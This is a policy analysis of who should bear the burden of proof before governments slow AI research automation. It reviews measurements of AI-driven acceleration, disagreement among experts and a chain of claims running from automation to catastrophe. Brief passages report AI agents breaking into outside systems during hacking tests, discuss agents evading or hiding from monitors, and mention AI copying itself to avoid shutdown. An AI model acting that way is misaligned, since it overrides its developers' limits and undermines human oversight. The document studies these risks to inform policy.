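# Who must prove what before governments slow AI research automation: burden of proof and precaution when experts disagree

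## Background: the decision, the two possible mistakes and the terms

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, code, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. Until recently people did nearly all of this work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a share in the low single digits before February 2025. Claude had progressed less in judgement, and Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence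 explosion?*, cite a broader Anthropic figure, the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems carried out on their own, with people supervising only in broad outline. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

A feedback loop gives reason to expect AI acceleration, meaning a rise in the rate of AI progress. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues also describe four frictions that could slow this loop. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, which may not grow fast enough. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up everything else. A training run can take three months or more, however fast the work around it goes.

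AI can speed up research without setting off runaway growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where an improvement in AI research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. In a hypothetical example, if each improvement makes possible another one 0.8 times as large, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to five times the first. If the factor is 1.2, each improvement is larger than the last until something lowers the factor to 1 or below.

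Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system builds a better successor. It is called "full" when the loop needs no human. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can form the loop together. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it need not involve one program rewriting its own code. If AI does a growing share of a laboratory's work, that does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

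An intelligence explosion is the disputed outcome in which the loop produces a very fast, large jump in capability. Chan and colleagues define it as the compression of years of progress into months or less. The definition given to interviewees in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also requires the process to sustain itself without humans past some point. A laboratory that did three years' work in three months with people still setting the direction would meet the first definition but might well fail the second. The first is more useful for policy because speed is what would leave a government no time to react.

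### The decision

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample was small and not random (182 people received an invitation), and the interviews predate the events of 2026, so the counts are a poor guide to opinion across the field. Warnings have since intensified, and in July 2026 employees of the leading companies asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

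A government that hears such a warning, and hears other experts reject it, can slow AI research automation or let it continue. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of progress at the frontier, which a government can do by a little or a lot without stopping it. Waiting for the experts to agree lets automation continue in the meantime. The wait may be long, because companies hold much of the data that could settle the disagreement, as Chan and colleagues note, and the most convincing evidence of runaway progress might appear only once it is under way.

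### Burden and standard of proof

Courts face a version of this problem whenever a trial ends with the facts still in doubt, because they have to give a verdict anyway. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that situation. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for the side that carries the burden to win.

Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, works through an injury case. The plaintiff carries the burden of proving that the defendant's negligence caused the injury. The standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. If the jury ends up at exactly 50/50, the defendant wins, even though nobody has shown that the defendant did not cause the injury. If the jury is certain either way, the burden makes no difference.

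People's benefits have depended on how an exact tie in the evidence was resolved. The U.S. Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule, under which a claimant won when the evidence balanced. In 1994 the Supreme Court struck the rule down because it took the burden of proof off the party asking for benefits, according to LSD.Law's summary for law students, *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*.

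In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors who think the accused is 70% likely to be guilty must acquit, though 70% would have been enough for the plaintiff to win the injury case. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas*, Burger (1979) explained the difference between the two standards as a way of allocating the risk of error. Private parties in a dispute over money share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society bears nearly all of it because a wrongful conviction does the accused so much harm.

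In *Addington*, Texas wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital, and the Court required clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". It found the first too weak for such a loss of liberty and the second too strong, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never prove anyone both ill and dangerous. Warnings about AI are also judgements of future danger, and a standard that no such judgement could meet would decide every case in advance.

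The phrase "burden of proof" also covers two duties that Solum distinguishes. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to raise an issue, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker on it. If a plaintiff has no evidence of causation, the judge ends the case before it reaches the jury. The two duties can fall on different people. A defendant who pleads self-defence usually has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the plea is false. A government could divide the duties over AI in the same way, requiring those who warn of danger to produce measurements and a plausible mechanism, and then requiring the companies to persuade it that continuing their research is safe.

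### What to believe and what to do meanwhile

A burden of proof in inquiry concerns who must support a claim before anyone believes it, whereas a burden in decision concerns what happens while nobody knows whether the claim is true. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that people constantly confuse the two. They say that when the aim is truth, everyone normally bears the same burden and no view is accepted by default. Uneven burdens belong mostly to practices with some other aim, such as protecting the rights of the accused.

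Dare and Kingsbury's example from medicine shows both burdens at work. In the early 1980s doctors held that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. From 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a link with a bacterium, *H. pylori*, and a 1988 trial of antibiotics supported their finding, but the U.S. National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. This was bad inquiry, because the profession treated the acid theory as true until the evidence against it became overwhelming. But Dare and Kingsbury concede that the existing drugs were safe and healed about 95% of patients within weeks, while the early antibiotics had real side effects. A doctor in the mid-1980s might therefore have had good reason to keep prescribing the old drugs, even without good reason to dismiss the bacterial explanation.

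They also describe a householder who offers a handyman a ladder. The householder has to show that the ladder is sound because wrongly trusting it could make the handyman fall off the roof, while wrongly rejecting it would only leave some leaves in the gutter. His burden comes from this difference in harm, not from having made the claim. The same reasoning underlies the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before science has settled it.

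A court that presumes innocence treats the accused as innocent without believing that he is. Similarly, a government can slow AI research automation without believing that an intelligence explosion is coming, or let the work continue without believing that one isn't. The usual error is to infer a belief from the decision, concluding that an explosion won't happen because nobody has proved it will, or that the danger must be real because the government has stepped in.

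*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a reply to Dare and Kingsbury, disputes that inquiry has so few uneven burdens. It separates the duty to possess evidence from the duty to provide it. On this view, someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct should present their evidence first, because making everyone else repeat the case for extinction would waste time, but everyone still needs evidence for what they believe. The reply also holds that the riskier it is to act on a belief, the more evidence a person needs for it.

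### The two mistakes

The government has two options and the world may be in either of two states, which gives four outcomes.

| | Carrying on would be dangerous | Carrying on would be safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | The slowdown averts a catastrophe, at the price of delay | False alarm: delay with nothing to show for it |
| **Continue** | Missed danger: a catastrophe that slowing would have prevented | Progress continues and its benefits arrive on time |

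A false alarm is slowing AI when carrying on would have been safe. It harms people who fall ill in the meantime, because it delays the medical cures that Chan and colleagues expect among the benefits of faster progress. A missed danger is carrying on when slowing would have prevented a catastrophe. While the evidence is uncertain, a rule about proof can reduce the risk of one mistake only by increasing the risk of the other.

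The balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on both the burden and the standard of proof, and the higher the standard, the more it matters who has the burden. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence supports a 30% chance of danger. If the standard is "more likely than not", the government lets research continue whichever side has the burden, because those who warn can show only a 30% chance of danger while the companies can show a 70% chance of safety. If the standard is 95%, neither side can meet it, so whoever has the burden loses. In 100 such cases, a government that puts the burden on those who warn would let research continue every time, with about 30 missed dangers and no false alarms. If it put the burden on the companies, it would slow research every time, with about 70 false alarms and no missed dangers.

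The table leaves out the case in which carrying on is dangerous but slowing down does not help because someone else carries on. In that case, the front-runner's lead matters, meaning the number of months by which a rival trails it in AI capability. If a front-runner with a six-month lead works at half speed for a year while the rival keeps its old pace, the front-runner makes six months' worth of progress, the rival makes twelve, and the lead is gone. A rival that relies on copying the front-runner would slow down too, so for such rivals this calculation is a worst case. Anthropic says that it would probably be good to slow down if that were possible, but warns that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

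### Why doing nothing is also a choice

When a government sets no rule, the effect is the same as deciding to put the burden of proof on those who warn of danger, because companies proceed in the meantime. Nobody has set a standard of proof either, so those who warn can't know how much evidence would be enough. Many of the people who bear the risk of a missed danger had no say in taking it.

One can still defend that arrangement. A government that slows research uses coercive power, which ordinarily needs a justification that leaving people alone does not. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. These are reasons to put the burden of proof on the side that wants intervention, and a government can weigh them like any others. The bare fact that work is already under way is a much weaker reason, particularly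 when the work is changing the situation month by month.

### When nobody agrees on the odds

Solum distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from ignorance, where they have no basis for doing so. Assuming equal odds does not remove the ignorance. In his example, if ice cream may be either too cold or just right, equal odds give each a probability of one half. Adding a third possibility, "almost too cold", lowers the chance of "too cold" to a third, though the ice cream has not changed. Similarly, someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance because it will either happen or not could end up with a third instead after remembering that progress might also speed up for a while and then level off.

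Deep uncertainty is a slightly wider notion that covers cases where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the list of possible outcomes. Each expert may have a probability estimate, but the estimates conflict and the experts have no accepted method for deciding which is right, so they cannot do a calculation that needs one agreed probability.

### The order of the steps

A government can still work through the decision in order.

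1. Split the warning into separate claims, because the evidence for a speed-up may be good where the evidence for a loss of control is thin, or the reverse.
2. Weigh the experts on each claim, including what they know at first hand and what they stand to gain.
3. Place the burden of proof on one side, or divide it.
4. Set the standard that this side has to meet.
5. Cost both mistakes, and go back to the standard if the costs differ from what it assumed.
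6. Choose a decision rule that works without agreed probabilities.
7. Choose the measure and its end. This takes a trigger, an observable event that by prior agreement obliges a government or company to act, and an exit condition, which states what someone must show before the slowdown may end.

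## Splitting the warning into claims that can be tested separately

The warning that AI is accelerating dangerously strings together six claims.

1. AI systems do research tasks.
2. AI systems run whole research processes, and people supply little more than the goal.
3. AI progress gets faster as a result.
4. The gain feeds on itself, and progress keeps accelerating.
5. Capability outruns oversight, so people can no longer reliably check or correct what the systems do.
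6. A catastrophe follows.

At the end of 2026, hardly anyone disputes that AI does research tasks. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, at least for some kinds of work. The evidence that this speedup will compound is thin, and the claims about oversight and catastrophe rest mostly on argument.

### AI does research tasks

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Real training runs have not become 52 times faster, since the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but the comparison between models is fair.

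Outside evidence comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It tests them on a large set of tasks that skilled people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the 20 November update. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

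The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current horizons are well past that easier range, so the trend exaggerates earlier progress more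 than recent progress.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, needs a clear signal of success.

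Anthropic used its own records to test Claude's research judgement. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were getting better at improving on bad choices, which is useful, but a model that directed research alone would also have to match the good ones.

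### AI runs whole research processes

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the central objection in a September 2026 Substack note. He argued that delegating a task to AI does not automate the process the task belongs to, and is not the same as faster progress. A researcher who delegates the coding still has to choose the experiment, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to do about it.

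The objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI did 80% of a project instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace. The project would finish five times as fast, and improving the AI's work on its 80% could not speed it up further. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. But the limit rises as the human share shrinks. If people did only 10% of the work, the project could finish ten times as fast, so the last few tasks that people still do matter far more than their number suggests.

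AI agents have run at least one research project nearly from end to end. Anthropic gave a team of them the open problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

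AI seems to handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He finds that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is 33 times longer when extrapolated from METR's benchmark than in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than in Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam derived the longer task lengths from models' scores on a different index. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat the task length from a benchmark as the length of job that a laboratory can hand over to AI.

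Anthropic's figure of 26% for work that AI did with only broad supervision is the most direct evidence on this question, but the company measured it itself. A better test would give whole projects to AI and to human teams, with the same budget and no human direction for the AI. Researchers would then judge the results without knowing which ones came from AI.

### AI progress gets faster

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times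 as fast would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate runs from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

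When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Unreleased models, however, strengthen the case for acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that data including these models don't fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, although the public models alone could be explained that way.

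Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A government that has only the published report therefore has to trust METR's judgement.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, provided some further support in April 2026, when it reported that three of the four measures it examined showed acceleration. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Together, these findings make a speed-up on checkable work likely, though its size is uncertain. They don't show whether work that depends on judgement has sped up too.

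### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Laboratories also use computing power for experiments (research compute), separately from what they use to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test will buy more research compute. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI multiplied the labour and the company multiplied its research compute by the same factor, labour would get 55% of the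 credit. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. One could reply that AI still caused the purchase, but the distinction still matters to a government because Tadepalli's account supports rules that restrict research compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must speed up researchers for capability to advance twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour, so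 tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's point applies here too, since three times the labour would have been enough if research compute had also tripled.

This is why much larger figures than METR's "twice" can circulate without contradicting it. They measure different things.

| What rose | By how much | Basis |
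|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Company records |
| Output per researcher at Anthropic, compared with having no AI, March 2026 | 4 times | Median guess of 130 staff |
| Speed of own work at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 times | Average in informal polls on the chat service Slack |
| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | METR's judgement from internal data |

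Self-reports are the weakest of these. In a survey on AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain in labour to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood, an AI safety group, thought in April that a gain this large was very unlikely. Code can be counted exactly, but it is less clear how much additional research it represents. Kwa (2026), also of METR and speaking for himself, calculates that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output per person, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before.

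A company could learn much more about AI's contribution to its research by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and comparing their results with those of the other teams. The company would lose some progress, which is presumably why a government might have to ask it to run the experiment.

### The gain feeds on itself

A doubled pace could be a single step up. Progress compounds only if the feedback loop outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

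Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI helps to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so a laboratory may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, Naam's estimate puts the present one at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so an improvement would lead to further improvements worth, in total, at most a quarter of the original. Full automation would not change that unless it also made the loop several times stronger.

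Naam argued on 27 September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report five weeks later weakens his case somewhat, but a year at a doubled pace is still compatible with a single step up in speed. Cotra reasons that holding a doubled pace already requires AI's contribution to keep growing, because the easy ideas run out faster. So the loop may be stronger than Naam thinks but still too weak to cause runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could prove him wrong.

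Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied to sceptical readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel mainly argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while still being poor at most jobs, and the models produced by that research would be better at everything. One reader objected that the hard part is defining a target that a model cannot game and building the training data. Patel answered with a study he had commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) than better designs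 did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which is work that AI researchers do themselves.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI would lack the skills to do the research. It does not address how much progress each round of research would yield, which is the subject of Naam's argument. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The most useful evidence would be a longer record, because the rate would settle at about twice the old one after a single step but would rise to three times, then four, in a compounding loop.

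### Capability outruns oversight, and catastrophe follows

Some forms of oversight are already falling behind. People at Anthropic cannot read all the code that Claude writes, so another instance of Claude now checks it. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is a real improvement, but other checks would have been needed to catch the rest.

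Outside oversight also depends on what companies disclose, and when. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this in November.

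In 2026 AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skill. These break-ins are direct evidence that agents pursuing a task can cross limits their developers meant them to respect, and that safeguards can fail. They are weaker evidence about more capable systems. The developers had told these agents to hack something, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents doing ordinary research would do the same. A more capable agent might understand its limits better and keep to them, or it might be better at evading them and hiding that it had. Companies could find out which is happening by instructing each new model to slip forbidden actions past their monitors, and publishing how often the monitors catch it.

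Governments have no record to consult when they judge the final step to catastrophe. Anthropic says AI systems that build their successors might solve the problem of keeping them safe, or today's rare failures might multiply from one generation to the next until people lose control. Any estimate of the risk is a judgement about systems that do not exist yet, so governments have to rely on experts more than they do when judging the speed of progress.

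### The arithmetic of the chain

Take it as settled that AI does research tasks, and give each of the other five claims an 80% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Someone who finds every step likely should still think that the chain as a whole will probably break somewhere. (One chance in three of a catastrophe would still be enormous.)

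It is easy to forget that each claim's probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. A common mistake is to estimate each claim separately and multiply the results as if the claims were independent, when in fact they share causes. Suppose all five claims depend on whether AI's skill at checkable tasks will extend to judgement, and that there is a 50% chance it will. Each claim has a 95% chance of being true if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't, which averages to 80%. The chance that all five are true is then 77% in the first case and 12% in the second. The average is 44%, compared with 33% if the claims were independent.

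Shared causes also mean that evidence about one claim changes the odds of the rest. In the same example, if later evidence established the first two of the five claims, the chance that the remaining three are all true would be 67%, compared with 51% if the claims were treated as independent. One claim being true can also make another less likely. For example, a visible speed-up might alarm companies and governments into spending more on oversight, making capability less likely to outrun it.

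The number of steps in the chain depends partly on how the warning is presented. Splitting each of the five claims in two and giving every half 80% would produce a probability of 11%, even though the facts were the same. A sceptic can therefore make any warning look improbable by adding steps, and an advocate can do the reverse by merging them. The result also covers only this one route to catastrophe.

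### Claims the decision does not need

A government's decision might not depend on every claim in the warning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. AI can make research much faster while people still choose every project, so the case for slowing does not require proof that AI runs whole research processes.

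Oversight can fall behind AI progress even without an intelligence explosion. If a safety test takes a year to develop and progress runs at a steady twice its old rate, then by the time the test is ready, AI will have changed as much as it used to in two years. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay on self-improvement, said in his preface that he was agnostic about an explosion. He also doubted how much the debate matters in practice, because AI is already improving so rapidly without one.

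Without the claims about whole processes and compounding, three uncertain claims remain, and multiplying 80% for each gives 51%. That is probably too high, since capability is less likely to outrun oversight when progress is merely fast. Whether the gain compounds still affects how long a government can safely wait, because it might have years to respond to a steady doubling but only months to respond to a compounding loop. It matters much less for deciding whether companies should have to report how fast their models are improving.

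## Weighing experts who disagree

An official who cannot check the science has to decide how much weight to give each expert. Experts disagree most about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. This is partly because they are answering different questions, but much of the disagreement remained after weeks of careful discussion, so a government has to be able to act while experts disagree.

### How far apart the experts are

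In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of short-term prediction. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

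To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute then recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts for *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Because the Institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the result shows how far apart the two ends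 of the debate are but gives little evidence of how many experts stand at each end.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a broader survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs every month. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

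A late-2025 survey of 272 experts looks far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone. But it counts a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe, while LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths. It also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The two panels may therefore disagree much less than the gap between 1% and 21.5% suggests. Before comparing any two estimates, an official should check what event each one covers, by what date and under what assumptions.

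Surveys about policy are even harder to convert into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% might favour slowing because the stakes are so high, while one who puts it at 10% might oppose slowing for fear that a less careful rival would get ahead.

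### Why discussion changes few minds

The sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 study could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

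Better measurements may not settle the disagreement, because experts draw different conclusions from the same data. For that reason, METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Institute.

Much of the dispute is about timing. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But the groups gave similar odds of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried experts and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. A government that sides with these sceptics is therefore betting that it has time to respond, which is a much weaker claim than that there is no risk.

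Scholars in any field seldom abandon their theories when they work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, who later led the interviews with 25 researchers, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Field found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as a potential agent that people might not be able to control. The groups differed in what they had read. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared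 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but his evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief, and people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the terms. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

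These gaps in knowledge are a reason to weigh experts separately on each claim in the warning. An engineer who trains models every day is a good witness on whether AI speeds up that work, but may never have studied whether a capable system would resist being shut down.

### What a track record is worth

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached that level in July 2025.

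A single miss is only weak evidence, since things with a 2.3% chance do happen, but it favours the experts, who gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The experts also gave higher probabilities to the results on three other AI tests. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the questions were independent. Faster AI progress than expected contributed to all four results, so the real strength of the evidence is somewhere between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1.

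Experts have gone on underestimating AI.

- In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a set of 15 problems that meant solving five.
- In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey even ended.
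- In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. These are famous problems in mathematics that carry a $1 million prize. AI had helped to solve two of them by November 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis.

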